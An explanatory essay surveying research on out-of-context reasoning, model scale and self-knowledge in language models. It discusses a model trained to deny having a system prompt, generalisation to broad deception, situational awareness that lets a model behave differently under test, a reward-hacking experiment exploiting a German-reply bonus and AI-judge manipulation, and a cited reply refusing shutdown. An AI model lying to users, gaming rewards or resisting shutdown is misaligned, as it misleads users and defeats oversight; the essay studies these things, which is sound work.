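# Out-of-Context Reasoning, Model Scale and Self-Knowledge in Language Models

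## The question and the terms needed to follow it

A large language model is a neural network trained on text until it can plausibly continue almost any passage. Some of these models can combine facts that appeared in their training data but not in the prompt, an ability researchers call out-of-context reasoning. Some can also describe a behavior they learned in training, even though no one ever described it to them. AI safety researchers study the two together, largely because of what these abilities might mean for a model that has learned to deceive.

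In *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay on the research blog of the AI company Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe a customer-service chatbot whose operator wants to keep its system prompt private. A system prompt is a block of instructions that the operator places ahead of every conversation. If a user asks what the system prompt is, the chatbot could say that it cannot disclose the contents or that it has no system prompt. Both replies keep the secret, but the second is false. They predict that training a model to give the false reply would make it more willing to lie, so they recommend the honest refusal.

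Suppose the developers train the model to make the denial anyway, using thousands of examples that all concern the same topic and serve the same purpose. The model might learn only to deny having a system prompt when the operator wants it hidden, a rule about as narrow as the data. Or it might learn something closer to "I am a system that misleads people", and go on to mislead them about a refund or the result of a safety test. The examples are consistent with either lesson, so the question is which one a model learns, and whether the answer changes as models get larger.

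### How a model comes by its behavior

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes building a model as a series of stages. Once the data are ready, the first stage is pretraining. Developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples, and a procedure adjusts the strengths of its internal connections, called weights or parameters, to reduce its mistakes. The number of weights is the usual measure of a model's size, or scale. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues documents. Given a question, it may answer or it may add more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. Marks and colleagues compare a base model to an author, since predicting the words of a character in a novel or a poster on a forum requires some representation of that person's aims and beliefs.

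Post-training turns the base model into a chat model. Developers train it on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", adjusting the weights so that the Assistant's replies come closer to what they want. Part of this is fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller, chosen dataset. Fine-tuning is also the main experimental tool in this field, because it lets a researcher add one behavior to a finished model and check what else changed. Many researchers fine-tune with a LoRA adapter, a small trainable addition to a model whose own weights stay frozen, because this takes fewer computing resources.

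The context window holds everything a model can read while it composes a reply: the system prompt, the conversation so far, any attached documents, and its own text up to that point. A model that sees ten worked examples in its prompt and solves the eleventh correctly is learning in context. Its weights don't change, and the examples are gone when the conversation ends. The trained denial, by contrast, was learned through changes to the weights. When a user asks about the system prompt, the window contains none of the thousands of training examples, and if the model can report anything about having learned from them, that information has to come from its weights.

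A chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out step by step before its final answer. It goes into the context window, where people can usually read it. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, uses "out-of-context reasoning" only for reasoning that is absent from the window and takes place inside the network, either as it produces the answer or during training. *Tell, don't show* (2023) explains why this matters for safety. Overseers can monitor the text if a model writes out a malign plan, but a plan it arrives at out of context exists only in the weights and the activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it computes), so there is no text to monitor.

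### Outputs, dispositions and scheming

The reply "I do not have a system prompt" is a deceptive output because training favored it for leaving the user with a false belief. Models also state many falsehoods by mistake, such as a wrong date, and these are not deceptive. Bengio and colleagues define deception somewhat more narrowly, as "systematically inducing false beliefs in others in pursuit of some goal".

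A deceptive disposition is a stable tendency to mislead, which can be seen only over many prompts. The disposition is context-bound if it appears only with the topics, values or cues that the model's training contained. For example, a model might always deny having a system prompt but be truthful about everything else. Transcripts about system prompts cannot distinguish this model from one that misleads people whenever it is useful, so a researcher has to test it on subjects where its training gave it no reason to lie.

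*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) gives scheming a stricter definition with three parts: the system has goals that differ from those its developers intended, it conceals them from human oversight, and it pursues them through complex plans. The trained denial meets none of these conditions, because the developers wanted it, they know about it, and it takes one sentence. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) also reserves the word for covert misalignment, and uses "scheming-related" for behavior that resembles scheming or might lead to it. *Scheming AIs* (2023) does not count deception on its own as scheming, nor goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training data and wrongly applies it to new situations.

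So even a broad habit of lying to users would not yet be scheming, though breadth matters a good deal for how dangerous scheming could become. According to *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, the most worrying schemers would probably have goals that stay the same across interactions. Without that consistency, the threat would be limited to particular deployments and easier for developers to deal with.

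### The argument in four steps

The case for expecting the broad lesson, and for expecting it more in larger models, runs as follows.

1. Inference: models draw general facts from scattered training data, and larger models do it better.
2. Self-attribution: when the data are the model's own trained outputs, it infers a fact about itself and can state it.
3. Breadth: that fact is general ("I mislead people") and does not depend on the value or the context of the training.
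4. Feedback: the resulting self-picture then guides what the model does in new contexts.

If all four steps hold, a developer who trains a model to tell one convenient lie will get a model that deceives in general, and this will happen more reliably with a large model than with a small one. Any of the steps can fail while the others hold, and each fails for different reasons.

The scale claim under inference has a source in *Taken out of context* (2023), a paper about situational awareness. The paper defines a model as situationally aware if it is aware that it is a model and can recognize whether it is being tested or deployed. Such a model could behave well on safety tests and harmfully afterwards. The paper suggests that situational awareness may emerge unexpectedly as a byproduct of scaling, and proposes predicting this through experiments on out-of-context reasoning, one of the abilities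 behind it. The results of such experiments remain open, since larger models might store more facts without getting better at combining them, or might improve only when they can write out their reasoning.

In the position paper *The Reasoning Trap*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) argue that self-attribution could arise from general reasoning ability. They claim nobody can guarantee that improving a model's general logical reasoning will leave its reasoning about itself unchanged. A rule of inference is valid whatever its premises are about, and no existing method of training for reasoning filters out premises about the reasoner. A model that reasons well enough could then try to infer from regularities in its own behavior what kind of entity it is.

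Valid rules of inference, however, do not supply premises. One of the paper's sample deductions uses the premise "I consistently produce preference aligned outputs", which a model cannot observe within a single conversation because it cannot see its other conversations. The premise would have to come from training. Self-attribution is the claim that training on a behavior also leaves a usable record of it, and better logic does not settle whether that claim is true.

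A model can also describe itself correctly without having inferred anything about itself. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) hypothesizes that models describe themselves from a shared picture of how AI assistants behave, which they learned from text about AI assistants. Pretraining data contains a lot of such text, but neither pretraining nor later training on human preferences rewards a model for keeping track of its own tendencies. A description based on the shared picture would be right some of the time, when the model happens to fit it.

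It is not obvious what "itself" refers to here. Marks and colleagues attribute traits to the Assistant, a character whose lines the network predicts, and treat the network as a different kind of thing. On their account, a self-picture would be the network's picture of that character. The four steps require a weaker assumption, only that some representation of what is true of the model persists across contexts and affects its behavior. Whether models have such a representation is part of the dispute.

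Breadth is where the account by Marks and colleagues, the persona selection model, has most to offer. Pretraining, they propose, teaches a network a distribution over possible characters, and each later training example then serves as evidence about which of them the Assistant is. Written as Bayes' rule, training on a reply *y* to a prompt *x* changes the weight of a hypothesis *h* about the Assistant like this:

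p(*h* | *x*, *y*) ∝ p(*h*) · p(*y* | *x*, *h*)

Consider an honest Assistant, a general liar, and a discreet Assistant that denies having a system prompt but is otherwise truthful. Suppose, for illustration, that the honest one would produce the denial 1 time in 100 and the other two 90 times in 100. Each training example containing the denial then makes the honest hypothesis 90 times less likely relative to either of the others. No number of these examples would distinguish the liar from the discreet Assistant, because both would produce the denial equally often. Which of the two is favored depends on the prior, which is what the network has absorbed from human writing about whether people who lie about one thing lie about others.

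The training set might also include ordinary dialogues in which the Assistant tells the truth. If the general liar would tell the truth in only half of such dialogues and the discreet Assistant in all of them, ten dialogues favor the discreet Assistant by 2¹⁰, or about a thousand to one. Breadth could therefore hold for one training set and fail for another that contains the same lies. Real training need not follow this arithmetic. Marks and colleagues themselves find the strict view that fine-tuning is simply this kind of conditioning somewhat too strong for the evidence.

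Anthropic seems to take breadth seriously in practice. *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, states that training even quite narrow behavior often has broad effects on the model's understanding of who Claude is. Its example is a rule to recommend professional help whenever a conversation turns emotional, even when this does not serve the person. The feared generalization begins "I am the kind of entity that cares more about covering myself". This is a developer's fairly strong working belief about its own product. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for broadly harmful behavior after fine-tuning on narrow bad data, but the argument's claim of breadth is about the model's self-picture, and behavior can spread without one.

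That possibility is also the main reason to doubt that feedback occurs. A model might answer "I mislead people" when asked, but that answer might be just a product of training, with no influence on anything else the model does. Self-description and broad deception would then rise together because the same change in the weights produces both. To establish feedback, an experimenter has to change the self-picture alone and see whether the behavior changes too. The persona selection model implies that it should, because on that account the network's representation of the Assistant's traits strongly influences what the assistant does. The proposal leaves open how complete that explanation is.

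If feedback fails, a narrow lie could still become a general one in some other way, and users would be no better off. But developers would need a different remedy, because correcting what the model represents about itself would not help.

### The rival expectation

The belief that larger models learn better also supports the opposite forecast. A more capable model should learn the condition on a behavior more exactly. It can represent "the user asks about the system prompt, and the operator wants it hidden", where a weaker model may form only a loose association between the Assistant and false statements. Scale would then confine the trained lie more closely to its context. In the terms of the sketch above, the discreet Assistant is the more complicated hypothesis, and the capable model is the one that can represent it and use the honest dialogues that support it.

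Marks and colleagues offer a useful analogy, though for a different purpose: a child praised for bullying learns to bully, while a child praised for playing a bully in the school play learns to act. The behavior may look much the same, but what the child learns depends on reading the situation correctly. They also state that their persona selection model does not assume a single persona that stays consistent across contexts. Training leaves a distribution over characters, and the content of the prompt narrows it further. The model is therefore compatible with both a broad lesson and one that applies only in certain contexts. They leave the question of how it depends on model scale to further work.

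Under both forecasts, a larger model may deny its system prompt more reliably when users ask about it. With the same fine-tuning, deception on unrelated subjects should increase with scale if the four-step argument is right and decrease if the rival is right. Each may be right for some training sets, with large models learning the exact condition when the data contain contrasting honest examples and generalizing widely when they do not. Even a context-bound result would not be entirely reassuring, because a model that misleads people only when a certain cue is present will pass every safety test that leaves the cue out.

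## Acting on facts met only in training

Suppose a user asks a language model who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born, and tells it to answer immediately. To answer correctly with Camilo José Cela, the model has to connect Swift with 1989 and 1989 with Cela, and neither connection appears in the question or in a reply that gives only a name. Evans (2026) uses this as his first example in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*. He requires out-of-context reasoning to be "non-trivial" as well as absent from the context window. If the model first writes that Swift was born in 1989 and that Cela won that year, the same answer counts as in-context reasoning, although both facts still came from its weights.

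This definition specifies where the reasoning steps take place but not where the premises come from. Evans's examples include a long arithmetic problem that a model solves without writing any working, even though every number is in the prompt. In a talk in December 2023, Evans gave a narrower definition. The premises had to be separate training documents and the prompt could hold only the question, which rules out in-context learning.

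Memorization is harder to rule out. If some web page mentioned that Cela won the prize in the year of Swift's birth, a model could repeat the sentence without inferring anything. Evans concedes that researchers often can't be sure whether a model inferred an answer or memorized it, and he looks for combinations of facts that probably nobody has written down. Researchers can also invent the facts, so that no earlier text could contain the conclusion.

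In ordinary generalization, a model trained on thousands of questions answered in German will answer a new question in German because it resembles the earlier ones. In the experiments below, the training text only states that a certain chatbot answers in German, and the model has to act on that statement without having seen any examples of the chatbot's answers.

### A definition based on influence

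*Taken out of context* gives an earlier definition, which applies when the connection between a prompt *x* and a training document *d* is not obvious and requires a sophisticated understanding of both. A model *M* reasons out of context if *d* influences its output *M*(*x*) and it would not have given the same output without *d* or another document containing the same information. For example, *d* might be a paper that describes a labeled dataset without including any of its data, and *x* an unlabeled item from that dataset. A model reasons out of context if it uses the paper to help guess the label.

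The researchers don't define "sophisticated" rigorously. They mean roughly the understanding that a human expert has and simple numerical representations of word meaning lack. They also grant that almost all reasoning by language models is out-of-context to some degree, since it relies on information from outside the prompt. In their example, a model replies in German to a question about the weather. It might do so because the prompt contains that instruction, because it memorized a training example with exactly that question and answer, or because one training document links the company in the prompt to a chatbot called Pangolin and another describes Pangolin as answering in German. The output is the same in all three cases, but only the third is out-of-context reasoning.

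*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) estimates a passage's influence, meaning how a model's weights, and hence its outputs, would change if that passage were added to the training data. One test case is a reply in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential passages shared short strings of words with the reply but had little to do with its meaning. One was about bishops in colonial America. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the top passages shared the reply's theme but few of its words. The most influential was a science fiction passage in which a computer named Hal pleads with its crew to stay.

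*Taken out of context* cites this work as evidence that out-of-context reasoning becomes more sophisticated with model size. The work supports that claim only under the broad 2023 definition of out-of-context reasoning.

A passage about a lonely computer can make a model more likely to give a certain kind of reply even if the model draws no conclusion from the passage, and Evans's wording requires the model to draw one. Grosse and colleagues also studied only pretrained models and could search only a fraction of the training text.

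### Seven fictitious chatbots

The main experiments in *Taken out of context* tested models on seven invented chatbots, each with an animal name and one habit. Pangolin, for instance, answers in German, and Aardvark responds to the name of a country with its international calling code. The researchers fine-tuned models on descriptions of these chatbots, but included no examples of their responses. They then gave each model a chatbot's name and a question, and checked whether it responded as that chatbot would. Each chatbot had 100 test questions, and the overall score is the average accuracy across the seven.

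The researchers began with the largest GPT-3 model, a base model with 175 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it for up to five passes through a dataset containing 300 copies of each one-sentence description. The model scored at most 6%, compared with 2% before fine-tuning, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise in the automatic scoring of one task. One pass through the data gave a better score than five.

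Next, the researchers replaced the copies with 300 paraphrases of each description, written by ChatGPT. For example, "The Pangolin AI replies in German" became "Want German? Talk to Pangolin". They checked by hand that no paraphrase contained an example of the task. This change alone raised accuracy to 17%. Accuracy was clearly above the baseline even when only a tenth of the descriptions were paraphrases.

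They also tried adding three auxiliary chatbots with both descriptions and demonstrations, so that the model might learn that descriptions predict behavior and apply this to the seven chatbots it had only read about. The demonstrations raised the score well above 17% when combined with paraphrases, but without paraphrases the score stayed at the baseline.

It is unclear why paraphrases matter so much. Word order may be part of the reason, because models that learn a fact in one direction often fail to recall it in the other (the reversal curse). A model trained on a single wording of a fact may be able to recite it but not use it. Pretraining data usually contain an important fact in many wordings, so a failure to reason out of context after training on one wording may not carry over to facts learned in pretraining.

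### How the scores changed with size

The scaling experiments used paraphrases and 50 demonstrations for each auxiliary chatbot. The table gives percent accuracy for the researchers' standard prompt, averaged over three fine-tuning runs. The GPT-3 figures for single tasks are rounded to the nearest ten, and the LLaMA-1 averages are calculated from the rows above them.

| Chatbot and described habit | GPT-3 0.4B | GPT-3 1.3B | GPT-3 6.7B | GPT-3 175B | LLaMA-1 7B | LLaMA-1 13B |
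|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quokka: always says "I am helpful, harmless, and honest" | 60 | 80 | 90 | 100 | 76 | 98 |
| Raccoon: gives the antonym of an adjective | 0 | 0 | 40 | 70 | 51 | 31 |
| Aardvark: gives a country's calling code | 0 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Narwhal: labels the sentiment of the input | 10 | 10 | 30 | 10 | 15 | 35 |
| Kakapo: extracts a name from the input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
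| Pangolin: answers in German | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Albatross: answers incorrectly | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 10 | 14 | 29 | 37 | 22 | 23 |

The averages rise with size in both families, as the researchers report, but the rows are much less orderly. Nearly all of the two smallest GPT-3 models' score comes from Quokka, which repeats a fixed phrase that appears in its own description. Without Quokka, they average about 2%, while the two larger ones average about 18% and 25%, so the GPT-3 trend still holds. The LLaMA-1 trend reverses without Quokka, with the smaller model scoring slightly higher, at 13% against 11%.

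The GPT-3 result also held up under several checks. The largest model beat the smallest with each of five prompt formats, although its score ranged from 19% to 42%. The researchers repeated the experiment with a separate set of language tasks, chosen automatically, and found the same pattern. They also mixed ordinary web text into the fine-tuning data to make it more like pretraining, and accuracy fell only modestly even when web text made up 80% of the data.

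Recalling a description was much easier than acting on it. The researchers tested recall with 50 prompts that the models had not seen, checking the answers for keywords, and with enough data even the smallest models reached the best possible performance. Recall is close to what the models practiced, since fine-tuning on descriptions trains a model to produce descriptions. To act as Raccoon, a model must treat the stored sentence as an instruction, apply it to a word such as "hot", and know the antonym. A small model can have the sentence and still fail to apply it or not know the antonym. Larger models were better at acting on descriptions and needed less data for both abilities.

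Some of that advantage arises because larger models are better at these tasks even when the instruction is in the prompt. Suppose a small model carries out 40% of instructions in its prompt and scores 20% from memory, while a large one carries out 80% and scores 40% from memory. The large model's score from memory is twice as high, but both models lose half their performance when they have to recall the instruction from training. When the researchers made this comparison, scores from memory were consistently lower than scores with the instruction in the prompt, the gap widened between the 6.7-billion and 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 models, and the ratio of the two scores followed no consistent pattern. In his 2023 talk, Evans said that after a rough correction for performance in context, out-of-context performance "does not improve very much with scale", and that better ways to measure this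 were needed.

*Tell, don't show*, a follow-up by Meinke and Evans, reports similar results. In one experiment, models learned to write short profiles of teachers from examples in which, for example, 80% of European teachers were men. Other training documents stated that nearly all teachers in one country, which was missing from the examples, were women. These statements shifted the models' predictions for that country even when the researchers reworded them to avoid "male" and "female", so simple word matching can't explain the whole effect.

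The shift was small, however. The statements multiplied the odds of the described gender by about 1.4 in the smallest GPT-3 model and by about 1.7 in the largest, which has more than 400 times as many parameters. With Llama-2, the 7-billion-parameter model shifted more than the 13-billion-parameter one. Unlike in the chatbot experiments, the examples contained a pattern that counteracted the statements, and a larger model may learn that pattern better too. Still, Meinke and Evans had expected larger models to rely more on stated facts, and found no strong evidence that they do.

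### Combining two documents

In the harder version of the chatbot experiment, the test prompt referred to the chatbot as "Latent's AI assistant" or "the AI assistant with a 64k context window" instead of using its name. Some training documents linked these labels to Pangolin, and others linked Pangolin to German, but none linked a label directly to German. A model had to make that connection without writing down the intermediate step.

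The best score in *Taken out of context* was 9%, from LLaMA-13B rather than the far larger GPT-3-175B. Parameter count alone therefore doesn't predict the result across model families, but because these two families also differ in other ways, this doesn't show that a larger model is worse. Scores were close to zero on nearly all tasks except answering in German, and they depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. With one wording, GPT-3 models answered in German on most test questions. The researchers argue that only out-of-context reasoning can explain this, since neither German nor Pangolin appeared in the prompt. That seems right, but success on one task with one wording is limited evidence of a general ability.

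These numbers are now mainly of historical interest. Evans describes GPT-3 as much weaker than recent models at multi-step reasoning, and newer tests with two facts have given quite different results. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* tested models on relations they had met only in training, such as *a* < *b* and *b* < *c*, and found that they mostly did better than chance but fell short of reasoning consistently.

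### Unreliable sources and a hidden reward

Real training data contain conflicting claims about AI systems, some outdated or false. To learn facts about itself from such data, a model would have to give more weight to sources that tend to be right. *Taken out of context* tests this with two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, which gave contradictory descriptions of 60 chatbots. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also included an unsourced statement that agreed with one of the outlets. The researchers varied how often these statements agreed with TechNews, then asked GPT-3-175B about the other 20 chatbots.

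When TechNews had been right every time, the model gave TechNews's version in 98% of cases. It did so in 100% of cases when TechNews had been right nine times in ten, and in 92% when TechNews had been right three times in four. When both outlets were equally reliable, the model chose TechNews 60% of the time. The model had learned each outlet's record from scattered examples and applied it to new chatbots. It only had to name the right task, though, and early results were inconclusive when the researchers asked models to perform the task described by the more reliable source.

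The last experiment tested whether a stored fact could help a model exploit a flaw in its own training. It used reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's outputs and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The model was LLaMA-7B, and the prompt asked how Pangolin would respond to a request for a one-sentence movie review. The reward for a reply *y* was

R(*y*) = sentiment(*y*) + 10 · is_german(*y*)

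where sentiment(*y*) runs from 0 to 1 and is_german(*y*) is 1 for a reply in German and 0 otherwise. An enthusiastic English review could therefore earn at most 1 point, while even a gloomy German one earned at least 10. Nothing in the prompt mentioned German.

One group of models was first fine-tuned on the chatbot descriptions, including Pangolin's. A control group was fine-tuned on the same data without the Pangolin descriptions. Over 50 runs per group, the control models wrote increasingly positive reviews but never found the bonus, and ended with an average reward of about 0.95. After 500 training steps, the models trained on the Pangolin descriptions replied in German 88% of the time and had an average reward of 9.16. Replying in German earned about 8.8 of those points and sentiment less than half a point, so these models had largely stopped pursuing the intended goal.

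Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that a model sometimes produces. A model that never answers an English request in German never receives the bonus for doing so. The description made German replies just likely enough for a few to appear, which the reward then reinforced. An out-of-context effect can therefore be very weak at first and still determine how a model behaves after training. A rate of the order of the 9% that LLaMA-7B scored as Pangolin in the earlier test is plenty for this kind of training, even though it would look like a near failure on a benchmark.

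Evans described a preliminary experiment with a more realistic loophole. His group fine-tuned a Llama model on statements that a model can get a high score from an AI judge by inserting text that manipulates the judge. When asked to write a movie review that would get a high score, the model tried this 4% of the time, while models not trained on those statements never did. Reinforcement learning quickly made it the dominant behavior. When the prompt said that a human would judge the review, the model never tried it.

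The German habit also stayed fairly narrow. After the reward training, *Taken out of context* tested the same models as two other chatbots, one described as speaking French and the other Spanish. Both used German more often than before, but the increase was at least ten times smaller than for Pangolin. Spanish replies from the Spanish-speaking chatbot rose from 0.01% to 0.15%, although the training had not rewarded Spanish. The researchers saw this as a faint sign that the models had also learned a more general rule, to speak whatever language their description calls for.

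### Facts about a model and facts about oneself

A model could know everything in the technical literature about how companies test language models and still not apply any of it to its own case. *Taken out of context* illustrates this with an analogy in which Brad Pitt wakes up with amnesia and reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt must take a daily medication for a serious illness. He now knows an important fact about Brad Pitt but lacks self-locating knowledge, so he won't look for the medication until it occurs to him that he might be Brad Pitt.

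The analogy comes from a long debate in philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) recounts John Perry's story of following a trail of sugar around a supermarket to find the shopper with the torn sack, until he realized that he was that shopper. He already believed that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped and fixed the sack only when he came to believe "I am making a mess". David Lewis imagined two gods who each know every fact about their world except which of the two he is. If such cases are possible, no amount of information about the world, described from the outside, is enough to know one's own place in it.

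This is why the full definition of situational awareness in *Taken out of context* has three conditions. The model must know in technical detail how developers build, test and deploy models like it. It must be able to recognize which of these stages it is in. And its knowledge of both must be self-locating. The researchers thought base models at the level of GPT-3 met at most the first condition.

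Their formal version defines the third condition by behavior. If what a model knows about itself implies that the output *ŷ* would earn the highest reward for a prompt *x*, then the model must output *ŷ*. This makes self-location testable, but it also assumes that the model seeks reward. A model that knew exactly what it was but had no interest in reward would fail the test. The researchers offer the formalization only to show that one is possible and don't claim that it is especially good.

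They also speculate about how pretraining could produce self-locating knowledge, even though it rewards a model only for predicting text. Information about which dataset it is being trained on might occasionally improve a model's predictions. Suppose the developers removed any document that shared a run of 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) with another, and a paper describing this filter was in the training data. If a passage has matched an earlier document for 1,999 tokens, the next token must differ. A model could infer this from the paper if it connected the paper to its own training. It could also learn the pattern directly from many examples, and the researchers acknowledge that this might always happen first. Alternatively, the simplest explanation of the data as a whole, which is heavily skewed toward American websites of the 2020s, might include the fact that a language model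 is being trained on it.

The chatbot experiments don't test for any of this. The prompt names or describes Pangolin, so the model never has to work out which chatbot it is. The same model also answers as six other chatbots with different habits, and it can't be all seven. The researchers write that even scores close to 100% would not have implied a dangerous form of situational awareness. Answering in German as Pangolin doesn't require a model to identify itself with Pangolin, just as someone can say which medication Brad Pitt takes without believing he is Brad Pitt.

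## Inferring a hidden fact from many training examples

In the chatbot experiments, at least one training document always stated the relevant fact, such as that Pangolin answers in German. A model trained to deny having a system prompt gets thousands of denials but no document stating "I mislead people", so it would have to infer this from the denials as a group. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can make this kind of inference in *Connecting the Dots*, using hidden facts about cities, coins and arithmetic.

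The researchers studied this because they worried that censoring training data might not keep dangerous knowledge from a model. A developer might delete every statement of a dangerous fact, such as how to synthesize a pathogen, but leave indirect evidence of it across many documents. A model that could piece this evidence together would learn the fact anyway, without writing down its reasoning.

### The setup

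The hidden fact is called a latent and written *z*. One process, φ_T, generates training documents that depend on *z*, and another, φ_E, generates test questions that depend on it:

*d*₁, *d*₂, …, *d*ₙ ~ φ_T(*z*)  and  *Q* ~ φ_E(*z*)

The researchers fine-tune a model on the documents and then ask it the questions, without including any training documents in the prompt or letting the model write out its reasoning. The questions differ in form from the documents and require knowledge from pretraining. Inductive out-of-context reasoning is the ability to infer *z* from many indirect observations in the training data and use it to answer such questions.

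Success is informative because the test questions differ in form from the training documents. Suppose *z* is the identity of "City 50337" and the documents give its distances from other cities. A model could predict many of those distances from something like a stored table of numbers, but the table wouldn't contain what people eat in City 50337. To answer a question about that, the model has to infer where the city is.

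The model could also answer correctly by guessing. Paris is a common answer to questions about cities, so a model might say "Paris" whatever number the question contains. An untrained model is a poor comparison because it often refuses to answer questions about a city it hasn't seen before. For most free-form questions, Treutlein and colleagues therefore used a shuffled baseline, which measures how often the trained model gives the same answer when asked about the wrong name. In the functions task, for example, they counted how often the model answered "x + 14" when asked about the other functions. A model that always gives one of the 19 correct definitions but can't match them to names scores 1/19, or about 5%.

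There were five tasks:

| Task | Example of a hidden fact | Example of training data | Example of a test question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | City 50337 is Paris | City 50337 is 16,900 km from Sydney | What country is City 50337 in? |
| Coins | Coin KLS lands heads 70% of the time | One flip of KLS came up heads | Is KLS more or less likely to land heads? |
| Functions | f(x) is x/3, rounded down | f(19) = 6 | Write a definition of f |
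| Mixture of functions | The outputs come from x − 1 or 3x | −1 gives −2, −59 gives −60, −87 gives −88 | Which functions could have produced the outputs? |
| Parity | A = 1, B = 0, C = 0 | A + B + C is odd | What is the value of B? |

### How much one coin flip is worth

The coins task shows most clearly why a model has to combine many documents, because each document reports the result of only one flip. Suppose a coin lands heads either 70% or 30% of the time. One head favors the first possibility by 7 to 3, and one tail favors the second by the same ratio, so no single flip decides between them. The odds from independent flips multiply, which means their logarithms add. If 100 flips give 70 heads and 30 tails, the evidence for the 70% coin is

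(70 − 30) × ln(0.7/0.3) = 40 × 0.847 ≈ 34 nats

A nat multiplies the odds by *e*, or about 2.7, so 34 nats correspond to odds of roughly 500 trillion to one.

Distinguishing a 70% coin from an 80% coin is much harder. A head favors the 80% coin by only 8 to 7, and even 80 heads in 100 flips give it odds of 13 to 1. Treutlein and colleagues calculate that an ideal observer needs at least 122 flips to pick the right coin nine times in ten.

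Each model trained on four coins, with 1,500 examples per coin. Two coins were fair, one favored heads, and one favored tails equally strongly. GPT-3.5 beat the baseline on questions about the direction of a bias, including a game in which it had to bet either 25 or 75 on heads, but it couldn't tell biased coins from fair ones. GPT-4 did very well on both kinds of question.

When the researchers asked whether the bias was 0.7 or 0.8, all the models preferred 0.8, including those trained on 0.7. But the models trained on 0.8 preferred it more strongly. The researchers could use the strength of this preference to tell which bias a model had trained on for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models.

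### A city known only by distances and directions

A city 16,900 km from Sydney lies somewhere on a large circle on the globe. A second distance usually narrows its location to two points, and a third to one. Treutlein and colleagues made the distances less precise by adding a random error of up to 200 km to each and rounding the result to the nearest 100 km.

The hidden cities were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, each labeled with a random five-digit number. For each one, the researchers chose 500 known cities at least 2,000 km away, so that a model couldn't identify the hidden city from a close neighbor. They wrote five versions of a distance question and five of a compass-direction question for each pair of hidden and known cities. A few comparisons among the hidden cities brought the total to 5,045 examples per city, about half of them distances and half directions.

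The model also had a substantial hint. In training and testing, the system prompt included the information that a GPS company encodes cities around the world with unique IDs, and that the model had access to the cities' real names. The model therefore only had to infer which real city was City 50337.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 ten times, with different ID numbers each time and a single pass through the data. The models predicted distances to new faraway cities with an average error of 283 km. They named the hidden city correctly 56% of the time, not counting refusals. For the question about food, they chose among five dishes. For Paris, the correct answer was boeuf bourguignon, and the alternatives included beef Wellington and a Dutch cheese snack. The models gave the correct dish an average probability of 57%, compared with 20% for random guessing. This question requires an extra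 step because the model has to get from the city to the country and then to its food without writing anything down.

The researchers chose the five cities to avoid a problem they found in preliminary work. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 answered Istanbul, even when the training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. It could distinguish London from Paris but had trouble distinguishing Paris from a small French city. The researchers attribute these errors to a strong bias from pretraining toward well-known cities. The 56% score therefore comes from cities the model was already inclined to name.

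### Functions and parity

In the functions task, GPT-3.5 learned 19 functions, each named with six random letters, from examples that each gave the output for one input. It could then write correct Python definitions for most of the simple ones. It could also work backwards from an output to an input, although the training data only went from input to output. The model could use what it already knew about inverting arithmetic, which may be why it succeeded where the reversal curse would seem to predict failure.

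The failures followed no obvious pattern. The model correctly defined x − 1 about 65% of the time but showed no ability to define x + 5, often answering x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3 instead. In a separate run, it did well on x + 883. It did poorly on functions that both multiply and add, such as 3x + 2. Combining two functions was even harder. Treutlein and colleagues had to include examples of combining other functions in the training data, and even then the model beat the baseline by only 6% when applying one function to the output of another.

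The parity task used eight variables, each equal to 0 or 1. Each training example gave only whether a sum of four to six variables was odd or even, which usually isn't enough to determine the value of any one variable. Variables could repeat within a sum, so some examples do determine a single value, though finding it requires canceling the repeated terms. For example, A + A + B + B + C is odd exactly when C is 1. GPT-3.5 gave the correct values an average probability of 80%, compared with 50% for guessing.

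In the 2024 interview *Owain Evans on Situational Awareness and Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Evans, a co-author of the study, said he had informally asked alignment researchers beforehand whether models could do this, and for most of the results they had said no. His interviewer raised an objection from the forum LessWrong that a model already has the concept of a function like 3x + 1, so fine-tuning may only attach a new name to it, which would hardly count as reasoning. Evans replied that the models had learned quite a wide range of functions, but he accepted that this could be part of the explanation.

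The objection challenges the word "reasoning" more than the four-step argument. Models also have a concept of a liar from pretraining, and the argument could still proceed if fine-tuning only attached that concept to the Assistant. But if fine-tuning works this way, it should find familiar concepts more easily than unusual ones. It may therefore find the general liar more easily than the discreet Assistant, which lies only about its system prompt, just as it may find Istanbul more easily than Ankara.

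### The same examples in the prompt

A model might also answer these questions by memorizing training documents, recalling some of them when asked, and only then inferring the latent. To test this indirectly, Treutlein and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 up to 200 of the training documents in its prompt, without fine-tuning it or letting it write out its reasoning. It did worse than the fine-tuned models on every task. On locations, coins and parity it essentially failed, and giving it 200 documents instead of 10 made little or no difference. A model that can't find the pattern in documents in its prompt is unlikely to find it in documents it has to recall. The researchers conclude that the models probably learned the latent during fine-tuning. Evans suggests this could happen as the model finds a way to compress the data.

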